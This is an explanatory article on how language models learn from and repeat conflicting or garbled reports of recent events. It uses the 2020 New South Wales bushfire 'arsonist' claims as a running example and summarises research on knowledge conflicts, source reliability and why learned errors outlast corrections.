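# How language models should handle conflicting and garbled reports of recent events

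## The problem and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that generates text, and a growing number of people get news from chatbots built on such models. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about one in ten US adults consulted chatbots for news at least sometimes. A model has no reporters, so whatever it can state about a recent event comes from documents that people wrote, and many of those people were repeating somebody else. Some of the documents contradict one another, and some share an error copied from the same source.

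### One police statement and its retelling

On 6 January 2020, with large bushfires burning in south-eastern Australia, the New South Wales police published a statement about fire offences. The text survives in a local paper, The Beagle, as *Police take legal action against more than 180 people so far* (2020). Since 8 November 2019, police had taken legal action against 183 people, 40 of them juveniles, for 205 bushfire-related offences. "Legal action" ranged from a caution (a formal warning) to a criminal charge. Police had charged 24 people over alleged deliberately lit bushfires. They had acted against another 53 for allegedly ignoring a total fire ban and 47 for allegedly dropping a lit cigarette or match. These three groups total 124 people, and the statement gives no breakdown for the rest. Some of the offences were very minor, and one man was fined for lighting a fire to make a cup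 of tea, according to Snopes' *Were ‘Nearly 200’ People Arrested for Deliberately Starting Australia Bushfires?* (2020).

Facebook users gave a different account. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) quotes one post from that January saying "183 arsonists were arrested" in New South Wales, and another that put the police total at "over 180 arrests for arson". A 12 January post paired the claim of 183 arrests "for starting fires" with a photograph of the climate activist Greta Thunberg. AAP FactCheck rated the claim false in *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* (2021).

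The number of people linked to deliberate fire-lighting went from 24 to 183. The legal relationship changed as well: cautions and charges became arrests, and people whom police had accused became "arsonists", as if a court had already decided. Either change can occur without the other. "Police arrested 24 arsonists" has the right number and still misstates what police did and what anyone had proved. "Police charged 183 people over alleged deliberately lit fires" keeps the careful legal wording and gets the count wrong. Comparing figures alone would catch only the second. It would not help much with the original posts either, because 183 is a genuine police figure and a search for it leads straight to a genuine police document. (When Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on the posts, it often kept the arrest story after losing the number.)

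### Training, memory and retrieval

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, much of it copied from the web. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment in a passage. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the word or fragment that actually follows slightly more probable. After many repetitions, the weights hold a good deal of grammar and fact. This basic procedure treats a police statement and a Facebook post about that statement alike, as text to predict. Developers usually add later stages of training that reward accurate and helpful answers, but those stages start from the weights that the first stage produced.

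A model's memory, which researchers call "parametric knowledge", is what it can state from its weights alone, without any documents supplied to it. A model generally cannot look up which page a remembered statement came from. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues tested six commercial chatbots on questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting, all of it later than the models' cutoffs. With web search switched off, accuracy was 51–61% on questions with five options, compared with 20% for blind guessing. So the models often picked the right answer about events that their training data could not have contained, presumably by choosing the most plausible option. This is a hazard in news answers, because a model can state a plausible guess as confidently as a remembered fact.

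Retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), means fetching documents, usually through a search engine, and placing them in the model's input before it answers. This leaves the model's weights unchanged but gives it more text to work from, including text newer than its cutoff. In the same tests, systems with search on answered 89–97% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but they did worse when they had to produce the answer themselves. Retrieval also brings in whatever the search finds, so a query about arson in New South Wales can return the police statement, the Facebook post, or both.

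### Knowledge conflicts

A knowledge conflict is a contradiction within the information available to a model. *CONFLICTBANK* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test questions, describes earlier research as dividing conflicts into those present in the training text and those that appear when a retrieved document contradicts the model's memory. Its own experiments add a third kind, in which two supplied documents disagree. Keeping all three apart is clearer, and the bushfire reports include an example of each.

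A conflict within memory arises when a model's training data contains incompatible accounts. A model trained on both the police statement and the posts might answer "24 charged" to one phrasing of a question and "183 arrested" to another.

A conflict between memory and a document arises when retrieved text contradicts information stored in a model's weights. For example, a model may have memorized the figure of 24, while a search returns a Northern Daily Leader report on later police data, which puts the number of people facing action over allegedly deliberate fires at 55.

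Documents can conflict with each other regardless of what the model remembers. One search could return both a CNN (2020) report that 24 people had been charged in New South Wales over deliberately lit fires and Panorama.am's *Nearly 200 people arrested in Australia for deliberately setting fires* (2020).

Reports can appear to contradict each other even when nobody has made a mistake. Su and colleagues list three causes: false information, facts that change over time, and words with more than one meaning. In New South Wales, the word with more than one meaning was "deliberate". Police there classified 716 fires as deliberate, the Northern Daily Leader reported, but they applied the word to any fire that a person had lit, even without intent to harm life or property. A state inquiry later attributed only 11 fires to an arsonist trying to start a bushfire, according to *Climate change 'clearly'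 fuelled Australia bushfires* (Beatty, 2020). The two figures are compatible because the police and the inquiry were counting different things.

### Kinds of garbling

A firsthand source is a document or person with direct knowledge of the event, such as the police force reporting its own charges. A secondhand account relies on another report. Many secondhand accounts, including CNN's, are accurate. A garbled account is one whose content changed in retelling, by mistake or on purpose.

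Even a small change in how a claim is repeated can hide where it came from. In January 2020 a British foreign office minister, Heather Wheeler, said it was "widely reported on social media" that arsonists had started 75% of the fires in Australia. Richard Drax, a member of parliament, then repeated the figure to the House of Commons as fact. He cited Wheeler but left out her mention of social media, the only hint of the figure's origin. The BBC's *Australia fires* found no evidence for the figure, and the Foreign Office produced none of the social media reports.

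Six kinds of garbling recur often enough to need names.

- Mistranslation: a translator, human or machine, renders a word so that the claim changes, as would happen if a foreign word for "cautioned" came out in English as "arrested".
- Role reversal: a retelling swaps the person who acted with the person acted upon, or turns a denial into an assertion. Gary Worboys, a deputy commissioner of the New South Wales police, told reporters that "all of those people aren't [alleged] arsonists", in the version given by Ng (2020), in *Australia wildfires*; a report that had him calling them all arsonists would be a role reversal.
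- Changed number: a figure shifts while the rest of the story stays put, so that 24 charges become 183.
- Merged events: a writer joins details that belong to separate events or separate counts.
- Outdated version: a writer repeats an account after newer information has replaced it.
- Invented report: someone describes an event that never happened, or cites a source that never made the statement. Su and colleagues had a model write some for their tests, including a news item in which the actress Anne Hathaway wins the Hugo Award, a science fiction prize, for a debut novel.

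In one example of merging, two different counts both happened to be 183. On 7 January the newspaper The Australian ran a headline about an arson arrest toll of 183, a total that covered five states and several different periods, including the whole of 2019 for Victoria. A video from the conservative media group PragerU then announced nearly 200 arrests of arsonists since 8 November. FactCheck.org's *Setting the Record Straight on Climate Change and Arson in Australia’s Bushfires* (2020) traced the video's start date to the New South Wales police and its number to the newspaper. Panorama.am combined the same material differently, reporting that 183 people had been arrested across five states since November for 205 offences, though the 205 was the figure for New South Wales alone. The newspaper later changed its online text to clarify that the count ran from the start of 2019. The Australian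 Press Council accepted that the first version might have misled readers about the season, but found that the paper had taken reasonable steps to be accurate and had not breached its standards.

One account can also fit more than one of these names. The Facebook claim about 183 arsonists is a changed number when compared with the 24 people charged. It is also a merger, because it combines the larger group's size with the smaller group's alleged offence.

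### Why recent events are harder

Some accounts of old events are garbled, but those events usually also have a settled record in court judgments, inquiries, histories and encyclopaedia articles. For an event in the last weeks before a model's cutoff, the training data contains only a few early reports, so one bad account can make up a large share of them. The training data contains no reports of events after the cutoff.

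First reports also change. Suzgun and colleagues describe coverage of emerging news as incomplete at first and evolving as new facts surface. The figure of 24, correct on 6 January, was soon out of date. Later police data covered 267 people, 55 of them over allegedly deliberate fires. The two totals don't establish that the number of suspected fire-lighters more than doubled after 6 January. 2GB's *Police Commissioner warns those who accidentally start fires will be charged* dates the newer count from 1 August 2019, three months before the old count began, so some of the increase may come from the longer period. A model with only one of the totals can give an answer that was right on the day but is incomplete now, and a model with both can still infer a false trend.

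Corrections also arrive late, sometimes after the developers have finished collecting their data. A collection that ended on 10 January 2020 could include the police statement, the newspaper headline, the PragerU video and CNN's accurate report, all from 6 or 7 January, as well as the Snopes correction of 7 January. It would miss AAP FactCheck's verdict, first published on 16 January; FactCheck.org's account of how the two counts of 183 got mixed up, which quotes a letter of 15 January; and the inquiry's finding of 11 arson fires, which came out in late August. Retrieval can close this gap for an event several months old, but a search several hours after an event finds the same unsettled first reports, because nobody has written the correction yet.

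Corrections can also contain errors. Snopes rightly rejected the claim of nearly 200 arrests for deliberate fires, but wrote that police had "charged" all 183 people, when some had received only cautions. 2GB made the same mistake with the figure of 267. First-hand sources can also disappear. By September 2026 the original police page was no longer available, and Tian and Rizoiu had to rely on a copy that a news site had republished.

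### The task

A model first has to recognise that an account may be garbled. It then has to weigh the accounts that disagree, based on who had direct knowledge and who was repeating whom. Next, it has to check its memory against any retrieved documents. Only then can it write an answer without repeating the distortion or hiding what is known.

A user might ask whether police arrested 183 arsonists in New South Wales during the 2019–20 fires. When Tian and Rizoiu scored their models, they counted an account as fully supported only if it included the 24 people charged over allegedly deliberately lit fires, the right scope (New South Wales, from 8 November 2019 to the police statement of 6 January 2020), and the fact that the charges were unproven. The answer to this user also needs to explain that 183 people faced legal action of any kind over bushfire offences, including cautions. Otherwise,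 someone who has seen that figure in a dozen posts will assume that the model missed it. The answer should give the date of the count and mention that police later published higher totals over a longer period. A bare "no, that is false" would be accurate about the 183 arsonists, but it would leave the user unaware that police had charged anyone.

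## What a model learns when its training texts contradict each other

Next-word training treats accurate and garbled reports alike, so it does not automatically pick out the true version. An idealised model, built only to predict its training text as well as possible, would reproduce each version as often as it appears in that text.

### The frequency baseline

Suppose ten training passages contain the sentence "Police charged ___ people over deliberately lit fires", with 183 in the gap in seven of them and 24 in the other three. For each passage, the penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the number that actually follows. If the model gives 183 a probability of p and 24 the remainder, its average penalty is

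−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

What the police did doesn't affect the penalty, which is lowest at p = 0.7, the proportion of passages with the false figure. Using natural logarithms, the minimum is 0.61. A model that put 90% on the correct figure would have a penalty of 1.64, because it would give only 10% to the figure that appears in seven out of ten passages.

A chatbot's answers can be more lopsided than its probabilities. If it always outputs the most probable word, it answers 183 every time and never gives the figure from the three correct passages. Corrections may not restore the balance, since some are missing from the training data and others repeat the false claim in order to reject it. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found that when models were fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of texts) with documents that flagged a claim as false, they came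 to treat the claim as true.

Real models' recall of a fact depends considerably on how often it appears in their training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares a model's recall of facts with their approximate frequency in its training text. Across languages, the model was more likely to correctly recall facts that appeared often than rare ones, and this pattern appeared early in training and grew stronger. Because the comparison concerns true facts, it doesn't show whether training favors the true version of a fact over a false one that appears equally often.

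### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

That question is hard to answer using ordinary web text, because an accurate version may also be more common or better written. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) removed those differences by training small models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

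Two separate training sets contained different kinds of wrong solutions. In one set, the errors were random. The correct answer to 3(2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15, but a wrong solution might give 2x + 11, and the errors in other problems would follow no common pattern. In the other set, all wrong solutions to a type of problem followed the same false rule. For example, a rule that multiplies only the first term in a bracket turns a(b + c) into ab + c, and gives 2x + 5 for the same problem. An error is coherent if the false version is the same, or follows the same rule, wherever it appears.

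Krestnikov then listed every wrong completion that the error generator could have produced for a problem, 12 on average for the random errors, and computed

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + the sum of P(false) over all the listed wrong completions]

Each problem appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, so a model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct answer 50% of its probability. Anything above 50% is more than the correct answer's frequency in the training text can explain.

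| Parameters (adjustable weights) | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule | Pairwise test, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

At 86 million parameters, models gave correct answers 59.0% of the probability against random errors, and 59.4% on a second, differently built set of problems. The figures for smaller models are low partly because those models are weak at arithmetic. When Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems with no wrong solutions, the largest gave 99.7% of its probability to correct completions. The smallest gave them only 64.1%, and the rest went to answers it had never seen.

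The correct answers had no advantage over the single false rule at any size. Their shares were 43.5–48.8%, but the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text tends to get more probability. Among problems whose right and wrong solutions had the same length, the shares were 46.7–49.3%, so the lower figures don't show a bias towards false answers.

The last column of the table shows the more common test, which compares the correct completion with one wrong completion and counts how often the correct one gets more probability. This overstates the preference for truth whenever an error can take several forms. If a model gives the correct answer half of its probability and spreads the other half evenly over 12 wrong answers, each wrong answer gets about 4%. The correct answer then gets more probability in every comparison, although the model has no preference beyond frequency. At 86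 million parameters, the pairwise result was 37.4 points above chance, while the full share was only 9.0 points above chance.

The first version of Krestnikov's work relied on this test. Models trained with two false rules, picked at random for each problem, scored 79% on it, compared with 47% for models trained with one. This looked like evidence that inconsistency makes errors easier to filter out. But in another comparison the share barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

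When errors are scattered, the correct answer can still rank first without gaining any probability, which helps anyone who reads only the model's top answer. When the 86-million-parameter models had to write out solutions, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with the false rule.

### One mistranslation, many copies

Ten news sites report a foreign police statement, and six get it wrong. If the six make different mistakes, each mistake appears in one article and the correct version in four. If all six copied one news agency's mistranslation, that false version appears in six articles. Six articles are wrong in both cases, but the most common version is correct only in the first.

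Krestnikov's results suggest that training does little to favor the correct version in the second case. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest models gave the false solution more probability in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they did so in 90% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false answer. Random errors were less damaging. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter models gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

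An experiment on Wikipedia paragraphs more closely resembles mistranslation. Krestnikov used one fixed list to replace names throughout half of the training text, so every "France" there became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". A translation program would make the same sort of error if it rendered the word for "cautioned" as "arrested" in every article. The models gave the original paragraph a higher probability than the altered one in only 45.9–48.7% of pairs, so they showed no preference for the original.

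Copies can cause trouble even when they differ. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov let the wrong answer vary from problem to problem but made it predictable from a single visible digit. The correct share was 43–45%, versus 54–57% when the wrong answers were unpredictable. Even so, the correct answer remained more probable than the particular wrong answer in the training text, and the low share may partly reflect models that were less sure of their arithmetic.

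It is still unclear why unpredictable errors lose out to correct solutions. The original explanation was that a model can compress thousands of correct solutions into one rule but has to memorise random errors one by one. If so, a false rule should do worse when it requires the model to memorise more numbers. Krestnikov tested false rules that required 1, 4, 16 and 64 memorised numbers, and the correct share at 86 million parameters did not rise (55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%). The 55.6% is also an exception to the main finding, because there a single consistent false rule lost out somewhat to correct solutions. That rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

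These results come from small models and mostly concern mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems. The problem is probably worse for news, because a model can work out the answer to an equation from rules it learned from other equations, but it has no rule for working out how many people police charged in New South Wales. The nine-point advantage for correct answers may therefore shrink or vanish for an isolated fact about a recent event.

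A false report can still clash with other information in the training text, such as later court cases or a total that no longer adds up. Krestnikov tested a similar case by adding steps that checked the false rule's results against other calculations. The smallest models then favoured the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%. That experiment has only pairwise test results, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

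### Style as a clue to accuracy

Krestnikov's right and wrong solutions looked alike, but a police statement and a Facebook post differ in style. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model learns more from some styles of writing than from others when the facts conflict.

The researchers invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer, and gave every person a second, contradictory set of facts. Five biographies of each person used the first set and were written in one style, such as a newspaper's, while five used the second set and were written in another, such as that of social media. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, on these biographies. They then put both versions of each fact into short, plain sentences and checked which version the model gave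 the higher probability. A model with no preference for either style would give each version the higher probability half the time.

The newspaper version won 60.7% of the comparisons with social media and 63.9% of those with novels. Newspaper and scientific styles did about equally well. Correct spelling beat poor spelling in 59.5% of comparisons. Each person had just two versions, in equal numbers, so the objection to pairwise tests is weak here. But the results varied widely by type of fact, with newspaper style winning 77.6% of comparisons on birth dates and only 52.5% on employers.

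Newspaper style still beat social media (63.1%) when Li and colleagues wrote the test sentences like a novel, so the effect did not depend on a match in style between training and test sentences. It also appeared in three other models, two of them trained and tested on Chinese text, and it grew with model size in Pythia, a family of English models.

Li and colleagues proposed that models learn which features of a text go along with agreement with other texts. Newspaper articles tend to agree with the rest of the training text and novels often do not, so a model comes to learn more from text that looks like a newspaper article. To test this, they made up newspaper names and put one at the start of each biography. For some people, extra biographies with no named source agreed with one group of newspapers and not the other. For the rest, the model saw only the two contradictory versions of the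 biography.

The model favoured neither group of papers when the extra biographies were evenly divided between them. When nine in ten agreed with the first group, the model also favoured that group's account of people who had no extra biographies. The same method changed the model's preference for newspaper style over novels: evenly divided support removed it, and nine-to-one support for the novels reversed it. These were fine-tuning experiments on invented people, so they show that agreement can create such a preference, but not that it did so in the models' original training.

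The preference that Li and colleagues measured would have counted against the Facebook posts about 183 arsonists because of their style. It gives no protection against a garbled report in fluent news prose, such as Panorama.am's account of nearly 200 arrests, which was a news article with a headline. Nor does it help when machine translation turns a misreading into clean, well-spelled sentences. It may favour the false version if the accurate one survives mainly in hurried posts by people who were there.

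If models learn to absorb more from sources that agree with most other text, copied errors can mislead them. Agreement is a decent guide to accuracy when writers gather facts separately, but copying produces agreement too. Suppose twenty outlets reprint an agency's mistranslation and one reporter goes back to the original statement. The twenty outlets appear consistent with the rest of the text and the reporter does not, so a model that learned from this pattern would absorb more from those outlets the next time as well.

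### Learning which source is reliable

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, removed style as a factor by labelling sources with two random six-character strings that meant nothing to the model beforehand. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages.

In the first stage, the model was trained on questions and answers about famous people under random aliases. If "xyz" stood for Cleopatra, a question about what xyz did had the answer "queen". Separate lines, each with one of two labels, matched the aliases to names. Lines with the first label always agreed with the questions and answers, and lines with the second label never did. A line with the second label might identify "abc" as Socrates when the answers about abc fitted somebody else.

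The second stage introduced new aliases using only the labelled lines, without questions and answers to confirm or refute them. When the researchers then asked about the new people, the model answered better if a line with the reliable label had introduced the alias. The lines with the unreliable label were accurate this time, so only the label's history could explain the difference. Ordinary training had changed how much the model would learn from later text, without being designed to do so. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning.

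The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. Labels that were right half the time made no difference, but the effect grew as the labels became more reliable. At 95% reliability, the model absorbed false lines with the good label more than true lines with the bad one, even though questions and answers in the same training data contradicted the false lines. A false line with the good label is comparable to a garbled story in a respected newspaper.

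The position of the source label also seems to matter. The label affected answers to direct questions about who an alias was when it came before the person's name, but not when it came at the end of the line. Li and colleagues similarly found that their model's internal representations separated the two groups of newspapers when the paper's name opened a biography, but not when it closed one. A language model processes text from left to right, so a source named at the end of a passage cannot influence how the model processes the earlier words. News writers often put the attribution last ("…, police said"), although neither experiment tested real articles.

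A model can learn more from a reliable source without keeping a usable record of which source it was. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity during a question, which label had introduced the alias. With their standard word order, the classifier did no better than guessing. This suggests that the label had its effect when the model learned the line, and that the model did not look up the label again when answering. One possible mechanism is that the first stage aligned two kinds of weight change, so that learning a line with the reliable label also improved answers to questions about that alias. Measurements of those changes fit this account but don't show what caused the alignment.

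One result does not fit this explanation well. On direct questions about names, the model did better with lines under a completely new label than with lines under the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this, and when they merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable label. They also used artificial data and left it to later work to reproduce the effect on the kind of text that developers use.

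Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested conflicting sources more directly. They made up 60 chatbots and wrote two contradictory descriptions of each, one attributed to the invented outlet TechNews and the other to the invented outlet BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions without a source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. They fine-tuned OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and asked it what the remaining 20 chatbots did.

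The model gave TechNews' version 98% of the time when the unattributed descriptions always agreed with TechNews, 100% of the time at 90% agreement, and 92% at 75% agreement. At 50%, where neither outlet was more reliable, it did so 60% of the time, which suggests how noisy this small test was. The 75% case matters most for garbled news because the outlet was wrong about one chatbot in four, yet the model gave its version nearly every time, so it would have adopted most of the outlet's mistakes. The experiment tested only whether the model could recall a description. Early attempts to test whether it would act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

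Later researchers used real web addresses instead of invented labels, placing them in front of each document during a model's main training. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses on 60 billion word fragments matched the test results of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Broad quality scores and topic labels gave no speed-up. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores did help if they were detailed enough, though adding them to the addresses brought no further gain.

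Models can evidently use information about where a document came from, but learning faster does not mean choosing the better of two conflicting accounts. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a special marker in front of biographies improved a model's memory of them. The researchers believed that the marker helped the model recognise good sources, much as a web address would. But an address could also help by signalling a page's subject or format, and faster learning alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. A model's preferences among sources named in a user's prompt are easier to observe, and *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that repeating a less credible source could reverse them.

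### Where two contradictory memories sit

A model that has learned two versions of a fact may not show it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes one way to detect such a conflict in a model's memory, which is to measure how much its possible answers vary in meaning. Answers that vary little can still be wrong. In the tests reported in *KScope* (2025), models answering from memory more often held one consistent answer, right or wrong, than several conflicting ones. When their answers did conflict, the correct one was usually among them, so it may be possible to get the model to give it.

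Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for both versions of a contradicted fact inside four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. They invented 2,000 people and gave half of them contradictory biographies that differed in one fact, such as the university where a person had studied. They trained one copy of each model on all the biographies and another on a set without the contradictions.

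A language model processes text in layers, and researchers can estimate what it would predict if it stopped at any layer. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, both copies' predictions grew steadily more certain until around layer 40. After that, predictions from the copy trained without contradictions kept growing more certain, while the other copy's became less certain as probability moved to competing answers. The other three models showed the same pattern in their last few layers.

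Pham and colleagues then tried to change the answer from one version to the other. They worked with attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the current position, and picked the 30 that contributed most to each version. Multiplying the output of the wanted version's heads by five switched the answer in 84–99% of cases. Turning off the unwanted version's heads switched it in 43–65%.

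Both methods did worse on questions about real subjects, for which the researchers had created conflicts by adding altered facts to the training text. Amplification switched 48–78% of those answers, and turning heads off switched 33–52%, partly because the two versions shared many heads. When Pham and colleagues used only heads that served a single version, amplification switched 56–87% of the answers, but turning heads off switched only 20–51%. Suppressing a false version therefore works sometimes, but not reliably.

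The method also requires somebody to know both versions beforehand and choose between them, and it would promote a false answer as readily as a true one. Pham and colleagues found no sign of a shared mechanism that would work across contradictions. Heads that were important in at least half of the invented conflicts switched no more than 52% of the answers about invented people and 29% of those about real subjects. A shared mechanism may still exist, because the search was fairly coarse and left out the parts of the model between the attention layers, which earlier research had linked to factual recall. Without a shared mechanism, an engineer who wanted to suppress the story of the 183 arsonists would have to find the heads behind that story, then repeat the search for the next garbled report.

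## Why a learned error outlasts its correction

Further training on accurate text can replace a false story with the true one only if the training data includes the correction, and often it doesn't. If such training worked, developers would not need to find the attention heads behind each false story.

### Corrections missing from the data

A news correction can be missing from a dataset because it came too late, but even old official corrections can be missing. The European Union publishes corrigenda, notices in its Official Journal that state what a law should have said. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked whether these corrections had reached EurlexResources, a public collection of EU law for training language models. Each correction fixed an error in a single language version (French, Italian or English), similar to a mistranslation in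 foreign news. For instance, the French text of a directive on working time in road transport required employers to keep records for at least one year instead of two. The Italian text of the database directive had "and" where it needed "or".

Of the 2,082 errors that the search could test, 1,989 (95.5%) were still uncorrected in the collection. EurlexResources stores laws as first published, and Gracia found no corrigenda among 337,204 documents in three of its files. In a random sample of 100 errors, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a provision. The number drops to 20 without scope, the most debatable category.

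Copies of errors also spread beyond official sites. Gracia found at least 124 of 1,764 EU-law errors in FineWeb-2, a large collection of web pages, and 113 of those were on sites not run by the EU. peS2o, a collection of scientific papers, contained about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

Gracia then asked five models 59 questions whose answers differed between the published and corrected laws, without supplying any documents. The models gave neither version in 167 of 295 answers and said they didn't know in only one. Of the 127 answers that gave one of the versions, 57 (45%) gave the wrong one. The rate was 53% for corrections of scope and 32% for the others.

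Guessing between two plausible wordings would produce a similar error rate, so the models' answers don't prove that they had memorised the uncorrected laws. In a separate test, a model trained on legal text that included EurlexResources preferred the wrong wording no more often than the general model it was built from.

The models did no better when they were given both versions. When asked which of two passages applied, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, and naming the law made no difference. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When Gracia labelled each passage with its date and marked it as the original text or a corrigendum, those four chose correctly 99–100% of the time, and the smallest model did so 65% of the time. The labels made the task easy by identifying the correction, but the models had lacked exactly that information, because the wording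 of a law doesn't show that a later notice replaced it.

The study's main weakness is its reliance on one AI model, Anthropic's Claude, which classified the corrections, wrote the questions and judged the answers. Further sessions of the same model checked the work, and a law student reviewed only a small set of examples. Six of the study's controls failed, including the first check of the search behind the 95.5% figure, which matched in 24 of 30 cases. After Gracia changed the search rule, it passed on all 30 new cases. The 95.5% figure is probably more reliable than those for severity and model answers, because it depends mostly on matching text. Gracia also co-founded the company that develops the measurement tool.

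Articles written by models can put an error back into circulation. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) describes an experiment in which four models wrote short articles over five rounds, drawing on a supply of accounts in which false ones outnumbered correct ones three to one. In one branch, each round's articles became part of the next round's input, and in the other, outside material replaced them. Reusing the articles raised the share that contained the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points, but lowered the share that endorsed it by 8.33 points. An article can include the sentence "some accounts put the number of arrested arsonists at 183" without endorsing the figure, and the next writer still receives the whole claim.

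Removing the false details from the reused articles made little difference, presumably because outside sources kept supplying them. Liu studied text that models read as input and did not train any models on it. Training on such articles could still cause problems, since Mayne and colleagues found that models can learn a claim even from documents that flag it as false.

### The story without the number

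Correcting a false number may leave the rest of the story in place. Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a small open Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters) on three sets of training text. The first included the misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests, the second included corrected versions of those posts, and the third had neutral background text in the same positions. They repeated each condition three times with different random settings. The misleading passages made up 1.76% of the training text.

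The researchers then gave every model 12 requests for summaries, interpretations, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Ten of the requests did not mention arson. The claim that police had made arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the misleading posts, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after the neutral text. Models trained on the misleading posts made the claim in 2, 5 and 8 of 12 answers across the three repetitions of the experiment, while neither comparison group exceeded 1 in 12 in any repetition. The claim was most common in these models' briefings, appearing in seven of nine.

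Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others put the number of people police had arrested for arson at 13, 18 or 133. In these gist errors, the model retains the false story but not the exact number. A developer who searched the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false claims.

Models trained on corrected posts dropped most of the arrest claims, but their reports were still inaccurate. They gave a wrong number of people charged over deliberate fires in 18 of 36 answers, often writing 14 instead of 24. Models trained on the misleading posts made this error about as often (17 answers).

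Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately, to find out which part of the posts led the models to learn the false story. They asked three models per condition the four questions they had set before training, and the table gives the results.

| Number and wording in the training passages | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
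| 24 people charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The arrest wording produced the arrest story even without a false number. Models trained on it never gave the accurate account, that the people were charged over fires they allegedly lit deliberately, while models trained on the charge wording did so in at least half of their answers. In the 12 earlier requests, too, arrest claims appeared only after training on the arrest wording. Correcting every 183 to 24 in a dataset would therefore leave the more persistent error in place.

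Even when models were trained on fully accurate passages, only one of their 12 answers met Tian and Rizoiu's standard for a fully supported account.

In another test, the models gave the number of people charged over deliberate fires, and a fixed rule checked whether each answer was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure, 24, is below both thresholds. As training on the misleading posts continued, answers of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong results from the checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Most of the early answers of 183 had changed to 133, which is also above both thresholds.

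Models trained on neutral text, which never saw the posts, also drifted towards 133 and ended with 68 wrong results of 96. Only the difference between 86 and 68 can therefore count as an effect of the misinformation, and the drift does not establish that the model forgot the number but remembered that it was large. The written answers are stronger evidence, because the comparison models rarely made the false claim in them. That evidence still comes from a single rumour and a small model, and few rumours would make up 1.76% of a commercial model's training text.

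### Restored answers and failed decisions

The bushfire experiment replaced the misleading posts with corrected ones, so it doesn't show what happens when a correction arrives after a model has learned the error. Tian and Rizoiu tested that with a game called Guess the Capital.

Models were first trained on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In the game that follows, a simple program has to pick France's capital from eight city cards, including Paris and Berlin. The program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each on whether the capital is one of four named cities. The model answers from memory, without seeing all eight cards. Each card has its own pattern of seven correct answers, and the program picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers.

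Any two patterns differ on four of the seven questions, so one wrong answer cannot change the choice. The program picks Berlin over Paris only if the model answers at least three of the four questions that separate them as though Berlin were the capital, or two if a tie-break also favours Berlin. The program's rule never changes, so its pick can change only if the model's answers do.

Tian and Rizoiu tried this with eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters. After training on the false statements, the models preferred the false capital to the true one in 95.8–100% of direct comparisons. In the game, their answers led to the false capital on only 2.7–21.3% of boards, 1.7–14.4 percentage points more than after matching training on true statements. Direct questions therefore overstated how often the false capital would determine a decision.

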